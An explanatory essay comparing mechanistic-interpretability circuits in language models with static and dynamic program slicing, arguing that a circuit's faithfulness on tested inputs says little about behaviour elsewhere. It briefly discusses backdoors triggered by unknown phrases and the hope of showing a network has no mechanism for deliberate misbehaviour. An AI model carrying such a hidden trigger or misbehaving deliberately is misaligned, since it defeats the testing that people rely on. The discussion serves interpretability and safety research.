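# What an explanation of a neural network on some inputs says about its behaviour on others

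## What does a circuit claim about a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying what happens inside it. Much of the work is finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence or adding two numbers. Researchers find a circuit by experimenting on a chosen set of inputs, then check it on more inputs of the same sort, but the network accepts any input. Researchers who publish a circuit claim less than the word "explanation" suggests, and exactly what they claim determines what an explanation that holds on some inputs implies about the rest.

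### Networks, components and ablation

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The heads and neurons add their results to a shared running total, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 added.

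Researchers draw a network as a graph. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), the nodes are parts such as "attention head 10 at layer 6" and the edges are direct causal routes from one part to another. A component is any part that an analysis treats as one unit, whether a neuron, a head or a connection between two heads. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections, usually a small one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divided GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, into a graph with 32,000 edges. For a task that involved completing a date with a later year, the search kept 68 of them.

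Ablation is the basic tool for deciding what belongs in a circuit. The researcher runs the network on an input, replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on that input) with other values, and checks how the network's output changes. If the output barely changes, the component was contributing little on that input.

The choice of replacement value matters more than one might expect. Zero is the simplest choice, but later parts of the network may rely on a component's usual value as a constant, and zero removes that too. An average over many inputs keeps what those inputs have in common and erases what varies between them. A third option is to use the component's activation from a different input, which is a value the component sometimes takes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice partly determines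 which task the circuit performs. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Average ablation leaves those out and isolates the components that determine which name it produces.

### Finding a circuit: Mary, John and the drink

The best-studied example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly.

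They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. A procedure like this defines a task distribution, which is a set of possible inputs and how often each comes up. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of them. For their ablations, they also needed sentences in which the task has no answer, so they filled the same templates with three different names.

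Then they worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the head's activation, only along its direct route to the output, with its activation from the three-name version. For a few late heads, this made a large difference to the right name's lead. They then looked for the earlier heads that those late heads depended on, and repeated the process for the earlier heads. The resulting circuit, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared before. A second group uses this to steer the final heads, the Name Movers, away from "John", and the Name Movers copy "Mary" to the output.

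When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, the right name's lead fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job had taken it over. Watching the intact network complete sentences would not have revealed these backup heads.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search. Their algorithm also starts at the output and works backwards, and at each connection it replaces the activation with the one from a corrupted version of the input. If the model's output distribution barely changes, the algorithm deletes the connection. Many later methods, as Rai and colleagues describe them, estimate how much every connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that performs well enough.

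### Faithfulness

"Well enough" needs a number, and the usual one is faithfulness, a measure of how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The now common formula is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the task score, such as the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated.

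Suppose the right name has an average lead of 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the empty model and 3.3 in the circuit. The full model gains 3.5 over the empty one, and the circuit gains 2.8. The circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the full model's gain that it recovers, which is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

The formula can give a result above 1 or below 0. Some components of a network lower the right answer's lead. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, two heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. A circuit that leaves such heads out can give the right name a larger lead than the full model does. If that lead is 4.7, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. If the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, so that the lead is −0.2, its faithfulness is −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2, which is worse than having no circuit at all. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues,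 2026) reports a score of 1.486 on the name task for an automated method, Edge Pruning. Rai and colleagues got −0.17 when they tested a circuit for addition on a task about which object is in which box.

Whether 1.2 is a better score than 0.8 depends on the purpose. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), separates two aims that earlier work often conflated. A higher score is better for finding the parts that help with a task, but someone who wants to know what the model actually does, including its mistakes, wants a score of 1, so 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

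The faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method, so a score reported without the method means little. Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-found circuit of 26 heads in three ways. It scored 0.956 with average values, 0.644 with activations from other inputs, and 0.906 with replacement values optimised to keep the output close to the full model's. The original figure of 87% came from a simpler ratio that does not subtract the empty model's result.

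### One prompt or many

A circuit of this kind summarises a whole dataset, while other methods explain a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that internal features representing Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the Texas step on this prompt. They call their cases "existence proofs" and suspect that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere, but say they cannot guarantee it.

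The restriction comes from how they build the explanation. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), describes a simplified stand-in for the model. It keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values on one prompt and adds corrections so that its outputs on that prompt match the model's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. By default, the resulting graphs show only the features active on that prompt, so they omit an inactive feature even if its inactivity mattered. Ameisen and colleagues want circuits that are valid globally, but say this work "falls short" of that. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also trace one circuit per prompt, using a different method.

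Both sorts are input-specific explanations, meaning that they describe how a model computes its output on one input or a limited set of inputs. The single-prompt sort is precise but covers only one prompt. The dataset sort covers more prompts, but averaging over them assumes that the model performs the same computation on each, which is often false.

### What the score supports

A reported faithfulness of 0.9 for a circuit means that, when everything outside the circuit is ablated in the stated way, the average task score on inputs from the task distribution is nine tenths of the way from the empty model's score to the full model's.

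Because faithfulness is calculated from an average over prompts, a circuit can get a perfect score and still differ from the model on individual prompts. Suppose the invented model has its lead of 4.0 on every prompt, while the circuit has a lead of 7.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. The circuit's average lead is 4.0 and its faithfulness is a perfect 1, yet on half the prompts it does no better than the empty model. Real circuits show a milder version of this. Miller and colleagues found that the Mary and John circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, with scores for the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the worst cases and found that this circuit, and another for completing code documentation, behaved differently from the full model even on harmless sentences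 from the original task.

Zhang and colleagues reported that, with average ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because the model is wrong less than 1% of the time, this failure barely lowers the circuit's overall score.

The score implies nothing about inputs outside the task distribution. If GPT-2 small had one extra component, it could output exactly zero on every sentence the 15 templates can generate, and on all the three-name versions, but drastically change the network's behaviour on one other sentence. Ablating this component would change nothing on the test sentences, because its output there and all three possible replacements (zero, the average and the pasted-in value) are zero. The 26-head circuit would therefore keep exactly the same score, even though the network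 would behave differently on that other sentence.

A test also reveals little about how a circuit performs on very rare inputs. If a prompt comes up once in a million draws, a test on 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and if included, it counts for only one ten-thousandth of the average. The same heads may well do the same job on all sorts of other text, but showing this requires other evidence.

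### Three ways to leave the distribution

An off-distribution input is one that the task distribution never or almost never produces. The term covers at least three situations, and evidence about one may be only weak evidence about another.

The mildest change in the inputs is new wording of the same task. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. Their circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they expected that repeating both names would confuse the model. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The explanation succeeded in suggesting where the model would go wrong on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. The success is limited, though, because Wang and colleagues admit that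 someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that heads in it attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

A circuit for choosing between names does not predict how the network handles a new task, such as completing "12 + 9 =", which involves no names. Some of the same heads may also help produce that answer, in the same role or a different one.

The last situation is the rare trigger, where a perhaps otherwise ordinary input has an unusual feature that sets off behaviour the network shows nowhere else. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained a model to give when the input contains a particular phrase. Researchers can add new wordings and new tasks to a test set, but they have no obvious way to include a trigger they don't know.

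### Why people want to know

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting how models will act in unseen situations as one of the field's goals. It defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". This matters for safety because a finite set of tests cannot fully capture what a model does. Some behaviour, such as a backdoor, may appear only in circumstances that no tester foresaw. Examining the network's internals might reveal the mechanism before anyone encounters the input that triggers it.

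The most ambitious hope in the review by Sharkey and colleagues is to be able to say that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think a strong version of that claim needs substantial progress, and that narrower versions, such as one about a single dangerous subject, may come sooner. Both kinds of claim cover every input, so one counterexample refutes them, whereas a faithfulness score is an average over some inputs. If researchers find and check their circuits on a finite set of prompts, their explanations have the same weakness as the behavioural tests they were meant to improve on, unless knowledge of the mechanism generalises to more inputs than knowledge of the outputs does. Computer scientists have faced a similar problem in program slicing, where a fragment of a program may be valid for one run or for every run.

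## What do static and dynamic program slices guarantee?

A program slice is a part of a program that still computes some chosen value correctly when the rest is deleted. Mark Weiser introduced the idea in 1979 as an aid to debugging. A programmer who sees a wrong total wants to read only the statements that could have affected it, and Weiser found in a study published in 1982 that experienced programmers mentally pick these out while debugging. A slicing tool does this automatically, following a definition of what the slice must compute correctly and on which inputs.

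Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, explain slicing with a small program that halves an even number, and otherwise triples the number and adds one. Slightly rewritten, it looks like this:

```
1  read x
2  if x is even
3      res = x / 2
   otherwise
4      res = 3x + 1
5  print res
```

### Static slices: every input

Before slicing a program, one has to choose what the slice must preserve. A slicing criterion consists of a point in the program and the variables whose values matter there, such as res at line 5. Imagine a log that records the values of those variables each time the program reaches that point. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defines a slice of a program P as any executable program S that meets two conditions:

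- Deleting zero or more statements from P gives S.
- On every input on which P halts, S also halts and produces the same log.

Researchers now call this a static slice, because a tool can compute it from the program's text without running the program. Every program has at least one, since the whole program is a slice of itself.

The guarantee covers only inputs "on which P halts", so a slice may halt on an input where the original program runs forever. Binkley and Gallagher's survey chapter *Program Slicing* gives the example of an infinite loop followed by the statement c = 2. The slice for c at the last line is just c = 2, which finishes at once, although the original program never reaches that line. Weiser left such inputs out of the definition because there is no way to guarantee that a slice will run forever whenever the original does.

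A slicing tool traces two kinds of dependence, which *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) defines in terms of the routes a run could take through the program. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier one if it reads a variable that the earlier one sets, and some route between them does not overwrite that variable. It has a control dependence on a test if the test's outcome decides whether the statement runs. The tool starts at the criterion and works backwards, adding every statement that something already in the slice depends on, until it finds nothing new.

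In the even/odd program, line 5 prints res, which either line 3 or line 4 may have set, so the slice includes both. It also includes line 2, because the test there decides which of them runs, and line 1, because it gives x the value that lines 2, 3 and 4 read. The static slice is therefore the whole program. Tip gives an example where the slice is smaller than the program. His ten-line program computes both the sum and the product of the numbers from 1 to n, and the static slice for the product leaves out the three lines that deal with the sum.

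### Dynamic slices: one input

Debugging usually starts from one run that went wrong, and a slice that works for every input may contain a lot of code irrelevant to that run. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) therefore defines a slice for a single input. The criterion consists of the input, one moment in the run (such as the third time the program reaches line 8) and the variables of interest.

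A dynamic slice is also an executable program made by deleting statements from the original. On the chosen input, it must give the chosen variables the same values at the chosen moment as the original program does. Up to that moment, the sequence of statements it executes must be the original's sequence with the deleted statements removed. The definition places no requirements on the slice's behaviour on other inputs.

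For x = 3, the even/odd program executes lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 and prints 10. The dynamic slice for this input omits line 3, which never runs, and still prints 10. For x = 4, the original program prints 2, but the slice takes the even branch, which is now empty, and reaches line 5 with res unset.

If we may delete a test but keep a statement it controlled, lines 1, 4 and 5 also satisfy the definition. For x = 3 they print 10, following the same steps as the original program except for the missing test. For x = 4 they wrongly print 13. This is arguably a worse failure than leaving a variable without a value, because a programmer will probably notice the missing value, whereas 13 looks like a valid result.

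Korel and Laski also compute dynamic slices from dependences, but only those that occurred in the run. Their method records every statement as it executes. When a statement reads a variable, the method looks up which statement last set that variable and which tests determined that the reading statement would run. If one execution of a statement goes into the slice, the method also traces what the other executions of that statement depended on, so that loops repeat the right number of times.

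A dynamic slice can leave out even statements that ran. In another of Tip's examples, a loop sets x to 18 on its first pass and to 17 on its second. If the run ends there, the dynamic slice for the final value of x omits the assignment of 18, because the second pass overwrote it.

A dynamic slice can be much smaller than a static one. Korel and Laski ran a sorting program of 15 instructions on the list (2, 4), which is already in order. The program never changed the second number, so the dynamic slice for that number consists of two instructions, one that reads the list and one that prints it. The static slice for the whole list is the entire program. But when the two-instruction slice is run on the list (4, 2), it prints the list unsorted, so the second number is wrong. Korel and Laski acknowledge that a dynamic slice "cannot be used to support reasoning about all possible computations".

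### Soundness and precision

An analysis is sound if its claim holds for every input the claim covers. The dynamic slice for x = 3 is sound as a claim about x = 3 but false as a claim about all whole numbers. The four lines of code are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the slice alone which claim it supports.

The soundness gap is the difference between what holds on the inputs someone has examined and what holds on all inputs. For the slice that keeps the test, the gap consists of the even numbers. Running the slice on 5, 7 and 101 would not reveal the gap, because every odd number takes the same path through the program as 3. More successful runs would make the slice look more reliable without shrinking the gap.

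The same example shows that a dynamic slice can be correct for many inputs besides the one used to compute it. How many depends partly on the method used to find the slice. If a tool traced the dependences in a simple program without arrays or pointers, the slice will be correct for every input that follows the same execution path, because the same path produces the same dependences.

The definition of a dynamic slice doesn't guarantee that the slice will match the program on other inputs, even those that take the same path. Suppose a program sets y to 5, adds the input to y and prints the result. On input 0, the program still prints 5 without the addition, so deleting it leaves a valid dynamic slice. On input 1, the original program takes the same path and prints 6, but the slice prints 5. Tracing dependences would have kept the addition, because it set the value that the program printed,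 whereas deleting statements and checking whether the output changed on input 0 would have removed it.

Static slices computed from dependences cover every input on which the program halts, but they are imprecise because they keep statements that never matter. The computation counts a dependence if any path through the program's text could produce it, even if no input takes that path. If a program sets x to 2 and then tests whether x is greater than 1, the test always succeeds, but a tool that looks only at dependences will keep both branches.

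These errors can make the slice include too much, but they don't make it leave out anything that matters. *Unions of Slices are not Slices*, by De Lucia, Harman and colleagues, treats it as established that static slices built from dependence graphs are valid. It adds that the union of two valid dynamic slices is not always a valid dynamic slice.

A static slice omits only statements that cannot matter on any run, so programmers can safely ignore them. *Program Slicing*, a later survey by Gallagher and Binkley, describes how this saves work after a change to a program. A tool finds every statement that the change could affect, and programmers rerun only the tests that execute at least one of them. The same reasoning would be unsafe with a dynamic slice, because a statement that had no effect in one run may matter in another.

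### How large slices are

A static slice covers every input, but it is sometimes nearly as long as the program, and then it is of little use. Gallagher and Binkley report a study of dependence clusters in 45 programs. A dependence cluster is a group of statements that all depend on one another, so a slice for any one of them includes the whole cluster. Thirty of the programs had a cluster containing at least 20% of the code. One had a cluster containing 94% of its code, so a static slice for almost any statement in that program removes very little.

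Slicing removes a larger share of some other programs. Gallagher and Binkley also describe work by Maule and colleagues, who wanted to know which parts of itPublisch, a content management system with 78,133 lines of code, a change to its database could affect. The program queries the database in 417 places. Slicing reduced the code they had to consider by 63%, from 191,173 instructions to 70,050, which is a useful reduction but still leaves far more than anyone could read.

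Weiser computed a slice for every output statement in 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 executable statements each. The slices overlapped heavily, which Weiser attributes to how interrelated the parts of a compiler are. They contained unbroken runs of statements from the original programs, averaging about 12 statements in length.

None of these figures measures how much smaller a dynamic slice of the same program would be. The sorting example, with two instructions against fifteen, shows that the difference can be large, but Korel and Laski chose a tiny program and an input on which it had almost nothing to do.

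### Is every static slice also a dynamic slice?

It seems obvious that a slice valid for every input must be valid for any particular one. For the values of the chosen variables this is true. Korel and Laski's definition also restricts the route, however, and Binkley, Danicic and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical foundations of dynamic program slicing*, report that the relationship between the two kinds of slice is subtler than researchers had thought. One of them sets out the details in a doctoral thesis, Kiss (2008), *Program Code Analysis and Manipulation*, with this counterexample:

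```
1  x = 1
2  x = 2
3  if x > 1
4      y = 1
5  else
6      y = 1
7  z = y
```

Suppose the criterion is y at line 7. Deleting line 2 leaves a valid static slice, because y is 1 at line 7 with or without it. But the original program takes the first branch, through line 4, while the slice has x = 1 and takes the second, through line 6. Korel and Laski's definition forbids this change of path, so this static slice is not a dynamic slice in their sense, even though the program takes no input and can run in only one way.

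The counterexample is slightly artificial. A tool that traced dependences would have kept line 2, because the test depends on it. Such slices keep everything that determines the outcome of their tests, so they take the same branches as the original program. The mismatch arises because Weiser's definition accepts any fragment that produces the right values, for whatever reason.

Kiss argues that the route matters in debugging, where the slice should reproduce the behaviour that caused the fault, and may matter to a programmer who uses the slice to understand the original program. It matters much less to someone who wants to reuse the code elsewhere and only needs it to give the right results.

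Kiss separates three choices that the two definitions had combined: whether a slice must be correct for all inputs or just one, whether it must follow the original program's execution path, and whether it must be correct every time the program reaches the chosen statement or only on one particular occasion. The last choice matters in loops. If a loop gives y a special value only on its first pass, a slice that only has to be correct on the second pass can drop the code that sets that value.

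The three choices are independent, so they give eight kinds of slice. Weiser's definition and Korel and Laski's differ on all three, and Kiss says nobody had discussed the other six kinds. Without the requirement about the route, every static slice is also a dynamic slice for any input on which the program halts, as one would expect.

Kiss also proves a version of the common remark that dynamic slices are smaller than static ones. Without the route requirement, every smallest possible static slice contains a dynamic slice that is at least as small. This can fail when the requirement is added, because the definition may then rule out a short fragment that gives the right value by the wrong route.

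### Finding the smallest slice

Weiser proved that no tool can always find the smallest static slice, so some imprecision is unavoidable. The proof uses a program that reads x and then tests it. One branch runs arbitrary code that doesn't involve x and then sets x to 1. The other sets x to 2. After either branch, the program prints x.

The smallest slice includes the statement that sets x to 1 if and only if the arbitrary code before it finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches that statement. A tool that always found the smallest slice could therefore be used to determine whether any given piece of code finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general, so finding a smallest static slice is undecidable. A program can also have several smallest slices.

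Korel and Laski say that finding the smallest dynamic slice is undecidable too, citing Weiser's result. This seems too strong for their own definition, because a candidate slice only has to reproduce a finite stretch of one run. In principle, one could try every way of deleting statements and run each candidate for the required number of steps. The obstacle is the number of candidates, which doubles with every statement. A program of 15 statements has 32,768 candidates, and a program of 50 has more than a quadrillion.

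Laurence, Danicic and Hierons (2017) show in *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas* that some dynamic slicing problems probably have no efficient algorithm. They study program schemas, which keep a program's structure but replace its calculations and tests with symbols, so that "u + 1" becomes "f(u)". Most slicing algorithms already treat programs this way, since they trace which statements use which variables and ignore what the statements calculate. The schemas in the paper are linear, meaning no symbol occurs twice.

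Laurence and colleagues prove that, for slices that have to follow the original route, checking a proposed slice takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding one can be harder, since even deciding whether anything can be deleted is NP-complete. No algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

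The paper also defines a looser kind of dynamic slice, which may take a somewhat shorter route than the original program. These slices can be smaller, but the problems are no easier. Deciding whether such a slice can delete anything is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Checking a proposed slice is in co-NP, which means that every wrong slice has a counterexample that can be verified quickly, though finding it may take very long.

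Practical tools avoid these difficulties by tracing dependences along the recorded run. This method is fast and gives correct slices, but Laurence and colleagues point out that it may delete nothing even when a smaller slice exists.

Deleting statements one at a time until no more can be deleted doesn't solve the problem either. Laurence and colleagues construct a schema with two conditional statements, either of which can be deleted, but not both, because each can replace the other. The resulting slice therefore depends on the order of deletion. Both possible slices are minimal, in that nothing more can be deleted, but neither contains the other. In general, this kind of search can stop at a slice larger than necessary.

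### Between one input and all of them

Programmers often need a slice that is correct for more than one input but not necessarily for all of them. A quasi-static slice fixes the values of some input variables and lets the others vary. Suppose a program calculates sales tax from a country and a price. If the country is fixed as France, a quasi-static slice can drop the rules for every other country, but it must still be correct for all prices. Tip credits the idea to Venkatesh, who defined such slices but gave no algorithm for computing them.

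A conditioned slice has to be right for every input that satisfies a stated condition, such as "x is odd" or "the price is below 100". We can describe many of the other forms in the same way. A static slice has a condition that every input meets, and a quasi-static slice has a condition such as "the country is France". A dynamic slice has a condition that only one input meets, if we leave aside the requirement about the route.

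Gallagher and Binkley illustrate the difference with a program that reads a number, reverses its sign if it is negative, and then divides 1 by it. A slice for the input 42 can omit both the test and the reversal. A conditioned slice for all positive numbers can be identical line for line, but its guarantee covers every positive number rather than just 42.

Running the program on 42 shows only that the test failed once. The test is a potential dependence: it had no effect in this run but would have had one if it had succeeded. The conditioned slice's wider guarantee requires showing that the test fails for every positive number. Here that takes one line of arithmetic, but it can be very hard in a program with many interacting tests, and a tool that cannot show this must keep the code in the slice.

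In the even/odd program, the dynamic slice for x = 3 is also a conditioned slice for all odd numbers. A programmer who knows this condition can check whether a new number is odd before relying on the slice. If they knew only that the slice worked for 3, they would have to run the full program to find out whether the slice gives the right answer for 4.

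## Is a circuit a dynamic slice, and what follows if it is?

Researchers find a circuit by running a network on a limited set of inputs, removing the parts that seem not to matter, and checking that the rest still performs the task. Some slicing tools work almost the same way. If the resemblance holds, circuits have the same limits as dynamic slices. A circuit that matches the model on every test prompt may fail on the next one, just as the slice for x = 3 fails on x = 4.

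### Networks as programs

Olah (2022) already compared networks to programs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, pairing a network's parameters with a program's compiled code, its architecture with the processor that runs the code, and its activations with the program's memory. Networks and operating systems both have far too many possible inputs for anyone to examine one at a time. Programmers can still understand an operating system because its code is a finite description of what happens on every input. Olah hopes that researchers can learn to read a network's parameters in the same way.

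Olah's list does not include slicing. Adding it gives these pairs:

| Program slicing | Circuit research |
|---|---|
| Statement | Component |
| Slicing criterion | Task score |
| Test inputs | Task distribution |
| Deleting a statement | Ablating a component |
| Dynamic slice | Circuit |

A circuit corresponds to a dynamic slice rather than a static one because researchers decide what to leave out by looking at particular inputs. They therefore give up the advantage Olah saw in code, which is that code also describes what happens on inputs nobody has tried.

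Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) have already applied slicing to neural networks in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, NNSlicer, works on image classifiers. Its slicing criterion is a set of images and a set of output neurons, and the slice consists of the neurons and connections that contribute most to those outputs on those images. They call the method dynamic because each slice is specific to a set of inputs.

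NNSlicer first runs the network on all its training images and records every neuron's average activation. It then runs the images of interest and records how far each neuron departs from its average. Finally, it works backwards from the chosen outputs. For a neuron that adds up weighted inputs, it scores each input as

contribution = C × Δy × w × Δx

where C is the importance already assigned to the neuron, Δy is the neuron's departure from its own average, w is the connection's weight, and Δx is the input's departure from its average. The tool drops the smallest contributions and continues backwards through the rest.

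The resulting slices differ so much between inputs that they can help detect attacks. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the network's answer from the slice alone, and treated any mismatch as a sign of tampering. Across 17 kinds of attack on a small network, this method caught an average of 100% of adversarial images, and about one alarm in six was false. Two images that look identical to a person can therefore have clearly different slices.

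NNSlicer is a method for slicing image classifiers, not for finding circuits in language models. The argument in this section is new, not an established result. It involves treating a published circuit as a dynamic slice, comparing the two kinds of search, and using the comparison to draw conclusions about other inputs.

### Deleting lines and removing connections

The slicing method most like a circuit search is observation-based slicing, which Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014) introduced in *ORBS*. The tool, also called ORBS, tests deletions instead of tracing dependences. It deletes a line or a few neighbouring lines, compiles what is left, and runs it on a set of test inputs. It keeps the deletion if the chosen variable takes exactly the same values as in the original program, and otherwise puts the lines back. It goes through the program repeatedly until it can delete nothing more.

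The automated circuit search by Conmy and colleagues uses a similar loop but removes connections instead of lines. After each removal, it measures the average KL divergence from the full model's output, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If removing a connection raises this average by less than a chosen threshold, the search leaves the connection out.

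Both searches work backwards from the end, and in both the order of removal can change the result. Both also remove anything that isn't needed for the chosen inputs. Binkley and colleagues tried ORBS on bash, a command-line program with 118,167 lines of code. They chose a variable that holds a whole number converted from text, and ran bash's own arithmetic tests, which reach that point in the code 80,425 times. ORBS deleted 9,417 of the 10,804 lines in two of bash's files. When only the first 100 values had to match, it deleted another 510.

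In a further run they added a file that handles file-name matching. ORBS deleted all but six of the file's 1,100 lines, because the arithmetic tests never match file names. The deletion is correct for those tests. But a bash script can take a number from a file's name and calculate with it, and the slice could not run such a script properly.

Interchangeable parts, like the two conditional statements in the schema by Laurence and colleagues, cause the same problem in programs and networks. In an example from Binkley and colleagues, a program changes two variables from 0 to 1, divides 5 by their sum, and checks whether the result is positive. Deleting both assignments would make the program divide by zero, so ORBS deletes one and keeps the other.

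*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the network equivalent, an OR gate, in which either of two connections is enough to produce an effect. It proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one connection from each OR gate. The omitted connection also works, and on another input it may be the only one of the two that carries the signal.

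How much a slice leaves out depends heavily on the tests. Stiévenart, Binkley and De Roover (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Quasi-Static Executable Slices*, computed 2,741 slices of 62 programs. The static slices kept 48.2% of the program on average, and the observation-based slices kept 12.4%. The difference includes code that never matters, which the static slicer kept because it couldn't rule out that it did, and code that matters only on inputs missing from the tests. In 713 cases, the tests never reached the chosen variable, so the program still passed after ORBS, the observation-based slicer, deleted everything except an empty main function.

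Stiévenart, Binkley and De Roover note in an earlier paper, *QSES*, that an observation-based slice approaches the true slice from below as the test inputs approach the set of all possible inputs. If circuits behave the same way, a circuit found on a narrow task distribution will tend to be too small for a wider one.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike deleting a line of code, ablating a component leaves it in place and passes a different value to the later parts. When the replacement values come from other prompts, the circuit in effect has two inputs, and its answer can come from the wrong one. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found this in a code documentation circuit that names the next parameter in a list. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter named "file". The circuit favoured "file" even though the real prompt did not contain it.

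Deleting a line doesn't always remove its effect either. In one C program, Stiévenart and colleagues found that ORBS had deleted the line that set a variable to 0. The program still passed because the memory reserved for that variable happened to contain a 0 already, so the deletion was more or less an accidental zero ablation. ORBS then had to keep some otherwise useless declarations so that the variable stayed in the same place in memory.

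A larger difference is that ORBS requires an exact match on every test input, while circuit searches accept an approximate match on average. The search by Conmy and colleagues also applies its threshold to each removal separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. In the date task, it removed 31,932 of 32,000 connections. A threshold of 0.001, for example, would allow a total divergence of almost 32. The actual total is far lower because most removals change the output very little and some bring it closer to the model's, but the threshold doesn't guarantee a usefully low total.

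Unlike a dynamic slice, a circuit is not guaranteed to be right even on the inputs used to find it. For the Mary and John circuit, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* measured an average divergence of 5.15 over a million random pairings of prompts and replacement prompts, with a maximum of 14.64.

Static slicing doesn't solve the problem, because networks are too densely connected. In a transformer, the shared running total connects every head and neuron block to everything after it. Zhang and colleagues point out that almost all neurons in image classifiers contribute to the outputs to some degree, which is why NNSlicer ranks contributions instead of keeping everything with a path to the output. A static slice based on dependences would be correct on every input, but it would explain nothing because it would include nearly the whole network.

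Programmers can also ask which lines never ran during their tests, and be suspicious of them. Attention heads run on every input, so they have no such list. DeepXplore, a testing method that Zhang and colleagues describe, offers a rough substitute for neurons by measuring how many of them a set of test inputs activates. A neuron that stays inactive on every test is a useful warning, but one that is active on some test may still do something quite different on another input.

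None of these differences is a reason to trust a circuit more than a dynamic slice on new inputs, and the approximate match is a reason to trust it less.

### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show what faithfulness leaves open. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units. Each unit applies a ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

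y = ReLU(x1) + 10 × ReLU(x2 − 5)

Suppose a researcher studies only inputs where x1 is 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1. On all of them x2 − 5 is negative, so the second unit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The first unit alone also outputs 1, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit on these inputs. But if x1 is still 1 and x2 is 7, the second unit outputs 2, which the network multiplies by 10, so the network outputs 21 while the circuit still outputs 1.

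Now change the weight of 10 to 0 or to −10:

| Weight of the second unit | Network, x2 from 0 to 1 | Network, x2 = 7 | Circuit, x2 = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | −19 | 1 |

On the studied inputs, the three networks have the same outputs and the same activations in both units. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either, because the second unit's output and all three possible replacements are 0, as with the imaginary extra component in GPT-2 small. Any method that predicts the output at x2 = 7 from this evidence must make the same prediction for all three networks, so it can be right about at most one. Perfect faithfulness on the studied inputs therefore cannot determine what the network does on other inputs.

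The second unit is a silent component, meaning one that doesn't affect the output on the inputs studied but can affect it on others. (In the version with a weight of 0, the unit never affects the output, so it isn't a silent component.) A silent component is the network's counterpart to a potential dependence in a program.

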